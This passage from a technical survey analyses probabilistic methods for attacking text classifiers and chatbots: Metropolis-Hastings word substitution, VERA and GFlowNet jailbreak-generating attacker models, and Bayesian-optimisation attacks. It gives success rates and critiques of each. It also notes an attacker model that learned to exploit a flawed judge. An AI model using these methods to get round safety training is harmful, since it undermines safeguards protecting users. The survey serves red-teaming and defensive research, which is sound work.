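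The Metropolis-Hastings texts were also more fluent than the genetic algorithm's as measured by their probability under GPT-2, and the gradient-guided version scored best. But three volunteers who ranked 20 sets of attacked sentences from 1 (most fluent) to 3 placed the gradient-guided version last on average, at 2.03, behind the genetic algorithm at 1.93 and Metropolis-Hastings without gradients at 1.80. The sample is small, but it is a reason for caution about priors based on a language model, since a text can be probable under the model and still read badly.

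### Fraud's Bargain Attack

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) uses the same algorithm and includes closeness to the original text in the target distribution. Each step has a 0.6 probability of replacing a word, 0.2 of inserting one and 0.2 of removing one. The attack is more likely to choose positions where deleting the word would most reduce the classifier's score for the correct label. It draws new words partly from a language model that fills gaps in a text and partly from the old word's nearest neighbours in embedding space. It then uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject the change.

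Ni and colleagues attacked three BERT-type classifiers and a smaller neural network on four datasets of news stories, film reviews and short messages. They compared their attack with seven earlier ones, including A2T, which uses gradients to choose the words to replace. To measure what Metropolis-Hastings contributes, they also ran their attack without it, accepting every proposed change. The table gives the success rates against the BERT-type classifiers.

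| Texts | A2T | Best of the seven baselines | Fraud's Bargain without Metropolis-Hastings | Fraud's Bargain Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 15.3% | 76.8% | 21.4% | 81.9% |
| Short messages labelled by emotion | 48.1% | 99.1% | 44.9% | 99.2% |
| Film reviews, short | 41.7% | 96.6% | 52.4% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, long | 76.1% | 100% | 79.1% | 100% |

Fraud's Bargain Attack matched or beat the best baseline in every comparison, though mostly by a small margin, and it took much longer than some baselines. On the emotion messages it took 120 seconds per text, while PWWS, which replaces words in order of their estimated importance, took 0.7 seconds and succeeded on 91.8% of the messages. A2T can only replace words with synonyms, while Fraud's Bargain Attack can also insert and remove words, so the large gap between the two doesn't show that sampling is better than using gradients.

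The attack succeeded far less often without Metropolis-Hastings, especially on news stories. This is probably partly because a text drifts away from the original when the attack accepts every random change. Ni and colleagues counted a success only if the similarity score stayed above 0.5 and the attack had changed less than a quarter of the words. The comparison shows that the attack needs some rule for rejecting bad changes, but a simpler rule, such as keeping only the changes that raise the score, might have worked as well. The experiment doesn't test one.

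A follow-up, *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024), criticises the 2019 attack because it can't keep the number of changed words low. The new sampler treats that number as another unknown, and a further Metropolis-Hastings stage tries to restore original words. The targets of the 2019 and 2023 attacks all date from before 2025, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The sampling methods are still relevant because newer attacks use much the same approach.

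### Chains stopped at the first success

The Metropolis-Hastings attack of 2019 returns the first text that changes the label. Stopping there makes sense for an attacker who pays for every query, but the texts collected this way are not samples from the posterior.

In the example of the three paraphrases, suppose many chains start at the plain version, run the chatbot once at every step and stop as soon as it mislabels the review. About 91% of them would stop at the slangy version and 9% at the formal one, although the posterior gives the two versions nearly equal shares. This happens because the failure probability counts twice, once in the weights and again in the stopping rule. A developer who took the stopped texts for posterior samples would conclude that the formal version causes few failures, when it causes nearly half of them.

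Fraud's Bargain Attack runs for a fixed number of steps but returns only the successful text with the fewest changes. Both attacks use Metropolis-Hastings as a randomised search. Their success rates are still valid, because a text that fools the classifier is a success however the attack found it. But these rates measure the search's performance rather than the distribution over failures.

### Groups of failures that a chain never reaches

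Even a chain that keeps running after its first success may produce only one kind of failure. Suppose the sampler can get from the slangy version to the formal one only through the plain version, and the chatbot mislabels the plain version once in 100,000 runs instead of once in 1,000. The chain would then accept a move from slangy to plain about once in 1,056 proposals. Zhang and colleagues limited their chains to 200 proposals, and a chain of that length would have about a 17% chance of leaving the slangy version. A tester who kept seeing the same failure might take it for the only one.

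Delecki and colleagues run several chains from different starting points, 10 for the pendulum and 20 for the car. This makes the chains more likely to find every group of failures, but it doesn't ensure that each group gets the right share of the samples. If 15 of 20 chains start near the slangy version and none of them can leave, three quarters of the samples will be slangy regardless of the posterior. Another approach is to train a language model to write samples directly, though it can also miss a group that didn't come up during training.

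Ni and colleagues prove that their attack can get from any text to any other, by inserting all the words of the new text and then removing those of the old one. They call this property aperiodicity, which is normally the name of a different property. A sampler does need to be able to reach every text, but the proof only guarantees that the probability of reaching a given text is above zero. For a chain of realistic length, that probability may be negligible.

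### Scores in place of a prior and a likelihood

An attacker can run Metropolis-Hastings on any positive score, whether or not the score comes from a prior and a likelihood. Fraud's Bargain Attack uses

score(x′) = R + λ × Sim(x′, x),

where x is the original text, R is one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label, Sim is the similarity of the two texts, and λ sets the balance. R stops rising at 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels, so that the attack has no incentive to alter the meaning further once it has succeeded.

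This score adds its two parts, whereas a posterior multiplies them and so gives zero probability to any text on which the target never fails. With λ = 1 and a two-label classifier, for which R can't exceed 0.5, a successful text with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.4. The unaltered review, for which R might be 0.02, scores 1.02. If the g terms cancel, the chain will accept a proposed move from the successful text back to the original 73% of the time, even though the classifier labels the original correctly.

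Unrelated texts are a bigger problem. A misclassified one scores at least 0.5, which is still about a third of the successful text's score. Since there are vastly more unrelated texts than close paraphrases, together they would hold almost all of the probability. A chain that sampled this distribution correctly would therefore spend nearly all its time far from the original review, which would make the attack worse. The attack works because its chains are short, start at the original and must stay within limits on similarity and changed words.

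The most recent attack of this kind, *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), moves further from Bayes' rule. LBA attacks classifiers that reveal only their labels, so it cannot use the probability of failure. As a substitute, it counts how often a change at each position in the text has accompanied a wrong label, and raises e to the power of that count. A position with ten recorded successes gets about 148 times the weight of one with five. LBA multiplies this by a weighted sum of four measures of quality, such as similarity and grammar. Guo and colleagues call the two parts posterior and prior knowledge, but the weights change with every new success, so the chain has no fixed distribution to sample from, and LBA returns the best text it has found.

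LBA works well as a search method. With 50 queries per film review, LBA and four other label-only attacks all fooled BERT on 90.7% of reviews, because every attack begins with the same random search for a text that fools the model and then tries to bring that text closer to the original. LBA changed 14% of the words, compared with 22% for the next best attack. Against a small version of GPT-4o from March 2025, used as a review classifier, the success rate was 71.7%, and LBA changed 20% of the words, compared with 32%. Ten volunteers labelled a sample of the altered film reviews that had fooled BERT when LBA was given 100 queries per review. They chose the original label only 70.4% of the time. This was the best result of the five attacks, but it suggests that the sentiment of some reviews really had changed, so BERT was not necessarily wrong to label them differently.

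## Training a model to sample attacks

A Metropolis-Hastings attack has to run the target model many times for each new text it returns. An attacker can instead train a language model to write texts that make the target fail. Once trained, the model takes little compute to produce each new text. Suppose a search takes 1,000 queries to find a failing text, while training takes 50,000 queries and half of the trained model's texts make the target fail. Training then takes fewer queries overall for anyone who wants more than about 50 failing texts. Searching for a single failing text suits a developer who only wants to know whether a model can fail, but a trained sampler may be better for one who wants thousands of varied failures to train against.

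### Fitting a sampler to the posterior

The obvious distribution for the sampler to match is the posterior, P(x | failure) = P(failure | x) P(x) / Z. Variational inference makes this possible without computing Z. It takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family consists of the distributions that a given language model, the attacker model, could learn. Let q(x) be the probability that it writes the text x. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

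KL(q ‖ posterior) = average of [log q(x) − log P(x | failure)],

where the average is over texts drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting Bayes' rule for P(x | failure) and rearranging gives

log Z − KL(q ‖ posterior) = average of [log P(failure | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)].

Since log Z is the same for every q, the q that maximises the right-hand side also minimises the divergence, and the right-hand side doesn't contain Z. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log Z.

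The first of its three terms, the expected log-likelihood of failure, favours texts that make the target fail, and the second, the log prior, favours natural texts. The last term, −log q(x), averages to the entropy of q, which is higher when the sampler spreads its probability over more texts. The table gives the three terms for the chatbot that labels paraphrases of "Great character interaction". The plain, formal and slangy versions have prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the chatbot mislabels them 0.1%, 10% and 95% of the time.

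| Sampler | Log-likelihood | Log prior | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior itself | −6.42 | −0.36 | 0.36 | −6.42 |
| Always slangy | −0.05 | −4.61 | 0 | −4.66 |
| Half formal, half slangy | −1.18 | −3.51 | 0.69 | −3.99 |
| The posterior | −1.41 | −3.38 | 0.85 | −3.94 |

One total differs from the sum of its terms by 0.01 because of rounding. The posterior has the highest total, log Z = log 0.0194. A sampler that always writes the slangy version almost always succeeds, but it scores lower because it has no entropy and the slangy version is rare.

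The log prior and the entropy add up to −KL(q ‖ prior), so the objective is also

average of log P(failure | x) − KL(q ‖ prior).

This is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the prior. Developers train chatbots with an objective of the same form, a reward for good responses minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the general result. If the reward is r(x) and the penalty has weight β, the best distribution is proportional to P(x) e^(r(x)/β). If an attacker model can't represent this distribution exactly, the best it can do is get as close to it as possible in KL divergence.

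With r(x) = log P(failure | x), that distribution is the posterior when β = 1, but not at other values of β. At β = 0.5 the failure probability is squared, so the slangy version gets 91% of the samples and the formal one 9%. Metropolis-Hastings chains that stop at the first success give the same shares.

### VERA

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies variational inference to jailbreaks. For each behaviour that a chatbot should refuse, they train a small attacker model to approximate the posterior over texts that elicit it, using only the chatbot's responses. Their prior is the attacker model before training, given a description of the goal, rather than a distribution over what ordinary users write. So even if the attacker matched this posterior perfectly, a developer couldn't use it to learn which texts cause the most failures in everyday use.

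At each step of training, the attacker model writes a batch of texts and the target responds. VERA then computes

f(x) = log P(failure | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)

for each text and adjusts the attacker model so that texts with an above-average f become more likely. It does this with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs the gradients of the attacker model but not those of the target. VERA is therefore not a gradient-based attack.

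In the film-review example, training starts with q equal to the prior, so f is the log-likelihood: −6.91 for the plain version, −2.30 for the formal one and −0.05 for the slangy one. The average under q is −6.42. Only the plain version is below it, so probability moves from that version to the other two. At the posterior, f is −3.94 for every version, so probability stops moving.

Lochab and colleagues tested the diversity of VERA's attacks on 50 behaviours from HarmBench, with the 2023 chatbot Vicuna as the target. They compared VERA with GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, which both modify jailbreak templates written by people. With 100 texts per behaviour, VERA's texts overlapped substantially less with one another, as measured by BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. VERA's texts also had less in common with the attacker's initial instructions than the other methods' texts had with their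 templates.

Which method succeeded more often depended on whether the limit was on texts or time. With 100 texts each, the template methods did slightly better than VERA, but many of their templates worked on Vicuna without changes. When Lochab and colleagues removed those templates, both methods fell behind VERA. With 1,250 seconds each, VERA found more than five times as many successful texts as GPTFuzzer and 2.5 times as many as AutoDAN, although it also queried the target more often. VERA has to train a new attacker model for each behaviour.

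### Judge scores are not probabilities

VERA can't observe P(failure | x), so it uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 for a single response. The score is usable as a probability if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of responses with a score of 0.9 are real failures, and likewise for other scores. Lochab and colleagues checked that the scores were stable, and found an average standard deviation of 0.107 across ten responses to the same text. This doesn't show that the judge is calibrated, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

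A small error in the score of a common text can greatly change what the sampler produces. Suppose another model scores the chatbot's answers about the film review and gives the plain version 0.05 instead of 0.001. A sampler that matched these scores perfectly would produce the plain version 71% of the time instead of 5%.

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that exploited this kind of error. When an attacker model was trained with an older hate-speech classifier as the judge, it learned to write prompts that Llama 2 refused. In four examples, the classifier scored the refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard, a newer safety classifier, scored them at most 0.02. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge for all their safety-trained targets.

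Even with a perfect judge, VERA's training would undervalue texts that succeed only some of the time, because it takes the logarithm of one response's score. Suppose a text scores 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Its average score is 0.5, but its average log score is about the same as that of a text that always scores 0.10. Taking the logarithm of an average over many responses would reduce the problem but require more queries.

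The reward in VERA's objective is the logarithm of the judge score, although Lochab and colleagues also describe VERA as reinforcement learning with the score itself as the reward. If the reward were the failure probability itself, with a penalty weight of 1, the best sampler in the film-review example would produce the plain version 88% of the time, almost as often as the prior does.

### Training that stops at the first success

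VERA ends training as soon as one text gets a high enough score. If that happens in the first batch, the attacker model never changes and any further samples come from the prior. In one comparison, VERA succeeded on 94% of behaviours, while the untrained attacker model succeeded on 48.5% with the same number of texts, so training does matter in many cases. But the prior alone could produce a success for about half of the behaviours, and training may have stopped early on many of those.

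Lochab and colleagues stop early because longer training made the attacker model degenerate. With an accurate objective and reliable optimisation, more training would bring the sampler closer to the posterior. They also give the KL penalty a weight below 1, which by Dymetman's result makes the target distribution sharper than the posterior. VERA succeeded most often at this weight, and its success rate fell to 76.5% with no penalty and to 87.5% with a heavier one. These are sensible choices for an attack, but they make the frequencies of VERA's texts unreliable as estimates of posterior probabilities.

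### Why samplers collapse onto a few texts

Mode collapse occurs when a sampler ends up producing only a few of the texts it should cover. A mode is a group of texts with high probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained by reinforcement learning often collapse even when many outputs earn about the same reward.

Dymetman explains that under a yes-or-no reward, a model that always writes the same successful text gets the same average reward as one that samples from all the successful texts. Among models with equal reward, a KL penalty favours the one closest to the prior. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some of the original model's diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy.

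The penalty helps less if the model can't represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them successful. One candidate succeeds 93% of the time and divides its successes in the ideal proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the penalty is weak enough, the second scores better on the objective.

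The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(q ‖ posterior) averages over the sampler's own texts, so a text that the sampler never writes doesn't appear in it. Leaving out a mode that holds a share m of the posterior can add as little as −log(1 − m) to the divergence. A sampler could miss a hundred kinds of failure, each with 0.05% of the posterior, and still have a divergence of only about 0.05. The sampler that always writes the slangy version has a divergence of 0.71, so *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, goes too far in concluding that a model can collapse to one mode without penalty.

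The opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to any text that is possible under the posterior. But *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that minimising it requires samples from the posterior, the distribution the sampler is supposed to learn.

### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce objects with a probability proportional to a reward. If the reward R(x) is the prior times the failure probability, the target distribution is again the posterior, and Z is the sum of all the rewards. The best-known version for text uses the trajectory balance loss,

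loss(x) = [log Z′ + log q(x) − log R(x)]²,

where Z′ is an estimate of Z that the model learns during training. The loss is zero for every text only if q(x) = R(x)/Z′ throughout.

An attacker can compute this loss for any text, including one that the sampler no longer writes. Suppose the sampler in the film-review example now writes the formal version only once in 1,000 texts. If the attacker has kept a copy from earlier in training, the loss on that copy is about 38 when Z′ is correct, so training on it strongly raises the probability of the formal version. A method that trains only on the sampler's latest texts would rarely have the formal version to train on.

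Lee and colleagues used a GFlowNet for red-teaming, in which developers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Their reward is

R(x) = e^(L(x)/β) × P(x)^(1/γ),

where L(x) is the average log score that the judge gives to the target's responses, P(x) is the text's probability under the original attacker model, and β and γ set the balance between the two parts. With β = γ = 1 and accurate scores, this would be close to the posterior. Lee and colleagues used a β well below 1, which makes high scores count for much more. In the film-review example, raising the failure probabilities to the tenth power would leave almost nothing but the slangy version.

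The balance was hard to set. On safety-trained targets, the GFlowNet produced varied texts, but few succeeded as attacks. Lee and colleagues therefore added another stage. They collected the texts from GFlowNet training that scored high enough for both harm and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker model to imitate them. The collection stands in for samples from the target distribution, so this stage penalises the model for leaving out any of the collected texts. But it weights them all equally, so the final sampler no longer produces texts in proportion to their reward.

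The table shows the share of 1,024 sampled texts that succeeded, first on the version of Google's Gemma that Lee and colleagues trained the attackers against, then on three models not used in that training. These rates are per text, unlike an ASR over test cases. All the targets date from before 2025, so the figures are historical.

| Attacker training | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
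|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma because it had collapsed to nearly identical copies of one successful text. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, measures that score outputs one at a time can't detect mode collapse. The transfer results do suggest a problem, since the copies worked on Mistral but never on either Llama model. The two-stage sampler was less successful on Gemma and Mistral but much more successful on the other models. When Lee and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 instead, 65% of its texts worked on GPT-4o.

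Training on Llama 2 took about 42 hours for the GFlowNet and two for the imitation stage, compared with 103 hours for the method with a novelty bonus. To attack a new model, Lee and colleagues reused the collected texts, scoring them again on that model and repeating only the imitation stage. This worked better than using the old sampler unchanged.

They also used the attacks for defence, training one copy of Gemma per method to refuse that method's texts, then testing every copy on the texts from all the methods. The copy trained on the two-stage sampler's texts was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other copies could withstand the two-stage sampler. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but these benchmarks don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. The test also wasn't adaptive, since the attackers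 weren't retrained against the new copies.

### Stable-GFlowNet

The learned constant Z′ is a weak point of trajectory balance. If the estimate is twice the true value, every text's loss pulls its probability towards half of what it should be, which is impossible for all texts at once because the probabilities must sum to one. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove the constant by comparing two texts at a time:

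loss(x₁, x₂) = [log (q(x₁)/q(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

Z cancels, as it does in Metropolis-Hastings, so in the film-review example the sampler should write the formal version 0.947 times as often as the slangy one, whatever Z is. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the sampler gives every text a positive probability, the average loss is zero only when q(x) = R(x)/Z for every text.

The proof guarantees full coverage only when the loss is exactly zero. A sampler can have a loss near zero and still almost never write one version, because the loss is again averaged over the sampler's own texts. For example, a sampler that wrote the formal and slangy versions in the right ratio and the plain one once in a million texts would have a loss of about 0.0002. *Beyond Mode Collapse* makes a related criticism of FlowRL, a method based on GFlowNets that still minimises KL(q ‖ target) and so can miss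 modes. Stable-GFlowNet reduces this risk by also training on a store of varied, successful texts from earlier steps.

Kwon and colleagues made two further changes to cope with unreliable rewards. The first is that Stable-GFlowNet ignores pairs of texts whose rewards are too similar, because a target's responses vary from run to run and a small difference may be noise. This needn't change the optimum, as long as the remaining pairs connect all the texts. For example, if it ignored the formal-slangy pair, comparing each text with the plain version would still determine the ratio between them.

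The judge also gives some gibberish a moderate score, which can trap the sampler. Earlier methods discouraged gibberish by multiplying the reward by the text's probability under the original model. Stable-GFlowNet instead averages the probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text and penalises the text if the average is too low. In Bayesian terms, this replaces the prior with one that is nearly flat over fluent texts. That suits a broad search for failures, but the samples no longer reflect how often people write each text. With a flat prior over the three paraphrases, the formal version would make up under 10% of the samples instead of 46%.

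The main target was a small Qwen2.5 model from 2024, so these results are historical too. Of 1,024 texts from each sampler, 92.6% succeeded for Stable-GFlowNet and 93.8% for the GFlowNet with a learned constant. Kwon and colleagues then grouped the successful texts by meaning. Stable-GFlowNet's texts formed 134 groups on average, and the older method's formed about 18. When they scored the attacks with a judge not used in training, Stable-GFlowNet's success rate stayed at about 93% and its number of groups fell to 107, so most of the gain in variety doesn't depend on one judge's mistakes.

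Much of the improvement came from the fluency rule, which in single comparisons raised the number of groups from 14 to 67 with no change to the loss. The pairwise loss increased this to 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards increased it to 121. Two simpler ways to remove the learned constant, using the batch mean or median, reached 106 and 110. Kwon and colleagues accept that the pairwise form has no clear advantage by itself, but argue that it is useful because it lets them filter out noisy pairs.

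Stable-GFlowNet's advantage was also less clear on gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its texts formed 90 groups, compared with 6 for the older GFlowNet, but a language model given only a few example attacks produced 78. Stable-GFlowNet's count had a standard deviation of 24 over three runs.

### What a diversity score can show

Which sampler is more diverse can depend on how diversity is measured. The table compares four of the attackers that Kwon and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning, and Kwon and colleagues didn't retrain it for Qwen2.5. Attacks are more diverse when word overlap, measured by a version of BLEU, is lower and when difference in meaning, shown in the last column, is higher.

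| Attacker | Texts that succeeded | Groups | Word overlap | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shown a few examples | 2.5% | 21 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| GFlowNet, learned constant | 93.8% | 18 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Stable-GFlowNet has the most groups, but Jailbreak-R1 is ahead on both of the other measures. The number of groups depends heavily on how many texts succeed. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, and almost every one formed its own group, so a larger sample would very likely have produced more groups. The number also depends on the grouping method. In one run, Jailbreak-R1's successes formed 78 groups under the main method and only 8 under a method that looks for dense clusters. Stable-GFlowNet's count fell from 107 to 81 but was still the highest.

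We can infer even less about the causes of failure from low word overlap. "The characters are wickedly good together" and "The leads are sinfully fine as a pair" share only "the" and "are", but a chatbot could mislabel both because it takes slang praise literally. VERA's low BLEU scores show that its texts use different words, but not how many separate weaknesses those texts exploit, so they can't support Lochab and colleagues' claim to reveal the breadth of a model's vulnerability.

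Sorting attacks by topic is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the results depend on the classifier. Stable-GFlowNet and Jailbreak-R1 each covered seven of Llama Guard's harm categories, and the older GFlowNet covered four. No method found any attacks in the category for sexual crimes. Kwon and colleagues think the classifier puts most of these under violent crime, so the methods may have found some that were mislabeled.

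Better evidence comes from training the target on one sampler's attacks and testing it with another's. After the target had learned to refuse the older GFlowNet's texts, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's texts still succeeded. In the reverse case, only 0.03% of the older method's texts succeeded. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet found most of the weaknesses that the older method exploits, plus others. This test can't detect weaknesses that both samplers missed.

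Researchers can measure coverage directly only if they know in advance everything the sampler should find. Kwon and colleagues did this on a 16-by-16 grid with four peaks of high reward. The GFlowNet with a learned constant didn't adequately explore one peak, while the pairwise version covered all four relatively well. A developer could run a similar test on text by training a film-review classifier to mislabel any review that contains one of 20 rare words, then counting how many of those words appear in the sampler's successful texts. If the sampler found only 12, the developer would have good reason to doubt that it covers failures nobody planted.

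## Bayesian optimisation of attacks with few queries

Training a sampler can take tens of thousands of queries, which is too many for an attacker who pays for each one or whose account may be blocked. Bayesian optimisation is meant for attacks limited to a few hundred queries. The attacker predicts the scores of untried texts from the scores of those already tried, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses the next query on the text where it is likely to help most. This method uses a probability distribution over the target model's scores, whereas a sampler learns a distribution over texts.

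### Predicting the scores of untried texts

The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process. This statistical model describes the uncertain scores of any group of texts with a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. A kernel function determines how strongly the scores of two texts are correlated. The posterior after each query is also normal, so the attacker can calculate it exactly.

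Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, used a kernel that only checks which words match. (They are a different team from the Lee and colleagues who trained GFlowNets.) Their method is the Blockwise Bayesian Attack, or BBA. If the variance of each score is 1, the correlation between two texts of the same length is

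k(x, x′) = Π e^(−dᵢ/βᵢ),

where Π multiplies the terms for all word positions i, and dᵢ is 0 if the two texts have the same word at position i and 1 if they differ. The length-scale βᵢ is small if changing that word tends to change the score a lot, and large if it makes little difference.

Take the favourable review "Great character interaction" again. BBA's score is the classifier's raw score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its raw score for the correct one, so the attack succeeds when the score reaches 0. To use invented numbers, suppose the original review scores −2, which means that a classifier with two labels gives "positive" a probability of 88%. Suppose also that "great" has a length-scale of 0.5, "character" has one of 5, and the prior mean is 0.

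If x₀ is the original review, y is its score and the scores contain no noise, the posterior for an untried text x has

mean = k(x, x₀) y and standard deviation = √(1 − k(x, x₀)²).

Replacing "great" leaves a correlation of e^(−2), or 0.135, between the new text's score and the original's. The predicted mean is therefore 0.135 × (−2) = −0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Replacing "character" leaves a correlation of 0.819, so the predicted mean is −1.64 and the standard deviation is 0.57. The model therefore predicts, with fairly low uncertainty, that the second swap will change the score little.

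Once the attacker has tried several texts, the formulas become

mean = kᵀK⁻¹y and variance = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where y lists the observed scores, k lists the correlations between x and the tested texts, and K is the table of correlations among the tested texts. Inverting K prevents double counting, because two nearly identical texts provide little more evidence than one.

### Expected improvement

To choose the next query, BBA calculates the expected improvement of each candidate. This is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best score is b and the candidate has a predicted mean m and standard deviation s, then

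expected improvement = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z. A candidate can do well on this measure because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

| Word replaced | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | −0.27 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
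| character | −1.64 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The attacker therefore replaces "great" first. Much of this swap's advantage comes from the prior mean of 0, which places an unfamiliar text on the border between the two labels. BBA instead estimates the mean from the observed scores. If the mean were −2, both swaps would have a predicted score of −2, and the expected improvement would be 0.40 for "great" and 0.23 for the other word. The attacker would still replace "great" first, but only because the effect of that swap is more uncertain.

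Suppose the attacker now tries "grand" and the score rises to −0.5. The attacker could keep "grand" and also replace "character", or try a different word in place of "great", such as "gargantuan". The predicted means are close, at −0.41 for the first option and −0.30 for the second, but the standard deviations are 0.57 and 0.98, so the expected improvements are 0.28 and 0.50. The attacker therefore tries "gargantuan", which fooled BERT in the example from Morris and colleagues.

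But the kernel treats every replacement for "great" as equally different from it and from every other replacement, so the model didn't select "gargantuan" for its meaning. BBA can learn which positions matter, but it has to find the right word at each position by trial.

### How BBA handles long texts

Bayesian optimisation typically performs worse as the number of variables grows, a limitation already mentioned in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017), which reports an early attack of this kind. To avoid this problem with image classifiers, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, searched for a coarse pattern of changes and enlarged it to the size of the image. This let them attack with only 100 to 200 queries, but an attacker can't shrink a text in the same way.

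BBA instead divides the text into blocks of 40 consecutive words and works on one block at a time, beginning with the block whose deletion changes the score most. It first queries some random combinations of synonyms within the block. It then repeatedly fits the length-scales to the observed scores, calculates the expected improvement of texts that differ from the best one so far by a single word, and queries four of them. BBA picks four that have a high expected improvement and differ from one another, because four similar texts would provide little more information than one. If a full pass over the text fails, BBA ranks the blocks again using the length-scales it has learned and makes another pass.

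BBA needs only the target's output scores, so it isn't a gradient-based attack. The gradients used to fit the length-scales are those of the Gaussian process, not the target.

A second difficulty is that the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tested texts, so doubling the history makes each fit take about eight times as long. To limit this time, BBA uses only the texts it tried while working on the current block. If there are too many, it reduces them to a varied subset by history subsampling, which starts with a random text and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen.

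The search for a high score also does not favour texts with fewer changes, so the first successful text may contain many unnecessary ones. BBA then runs another round of Bayesian optimisation to look for a successful text with fewer changes, and stops when a set number of queries brings no improvement. When Lee and colleagues attacked a classifier of protein sequences using blocks of 80 positions, this second round reduced the changed share of the sequence from 25.1% to 2.6%, but raised the average number of queries from 57 to 403.

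### Results on text classifiers

AG News is a collection of news stories that classifiers sort into four topics. Using synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, BBA fooled a BERT classifier on 77.4% of the stories, with an average of 217 queries per story. The word-ranking attack PWWS succeeded on 57.1% with 367 queries. Without the step that reduces the number of edits, BBA used 124 queries.

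These averages cover all the attacked stories, including many where BBA fooled the model and PWWS couldn't. On the 262 stories where both attacks succeeded, BBA used 154 queries per story and PWWS used 311. BBA also changed fewer words, 14.0% compared with 17.8%.

The table gives more results against BERT. Each row compares BBA with one earlier attack, and both use that attack's source of replacement words. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is an evolutionary method that keeps a population of texts and moves them towards the best ones found so far. HowNet is a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning.

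| Texts | Replacements | Earlier attack | Its ASR | Its queries | BBA's ASR | BBA's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | WordNet | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| News stories | Word embeddings | TextFooler | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| News stories | HowNet | PSO | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |
| Film reviews, short | WordNet | PWWS | 82.0% | 143 | 88.3% | 94 |
| Film reviews, short | HowNet | PSO | 90.9% | 6,299 | 90.9% | 403 |
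| Film reviews, long | WordNet | PWWS | 97.6% | 1,672 | 99.6% | 449 |
| Film reviews, long | HowNet | PSO | 100% | 113,343 | 100% | 352 |

BBA never did worse than the earlier attack in either column, but the number of queries it saved depends on the attack it is compared with. On long film reviews, it used 73% fewer queries than PWWS but, in a separate comparison using WordNet synonyms, only about a third fewer than LSH, a greedy attack designed to save queries.

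The targets are BERT and other classifiers from before 2025, so the success rates describe older models. The baselines are all greedy or evolutionary. An attacker who has the target's weights can rank the swaps with a single gradient, and these experiments don't show whether BBA would need fewer queries than that method.

### How much of the gain comes from the Bayesian model

BBA uses a Gaussian process and PWWS doesn't, but the two attacks also have different search spaces. PWWS is greedy, so it goes through the words in a fixed order and doesn't return to earlier choices. For a review of 20 words with four synonyms each, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a greedy attack a search space of 81 texts. BBA can revise any word at any time, so it can in principle reach all 95 trillion combinations. This larger search space alone could explain a higher success rate.

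Comparing BBA with PSO helps to separate the two explanations, because both search the same combinations. Their success rates are equal on both kinds of film review. On news stories, BBA leads PSO by 3.6 points and the greedy attack PWWS by 20.3. This suggests that much of BBA's advantage in success rate over greedy attacks comes from its larger search space. BBA's main advantage over PSO is that it needs far fewer queries.

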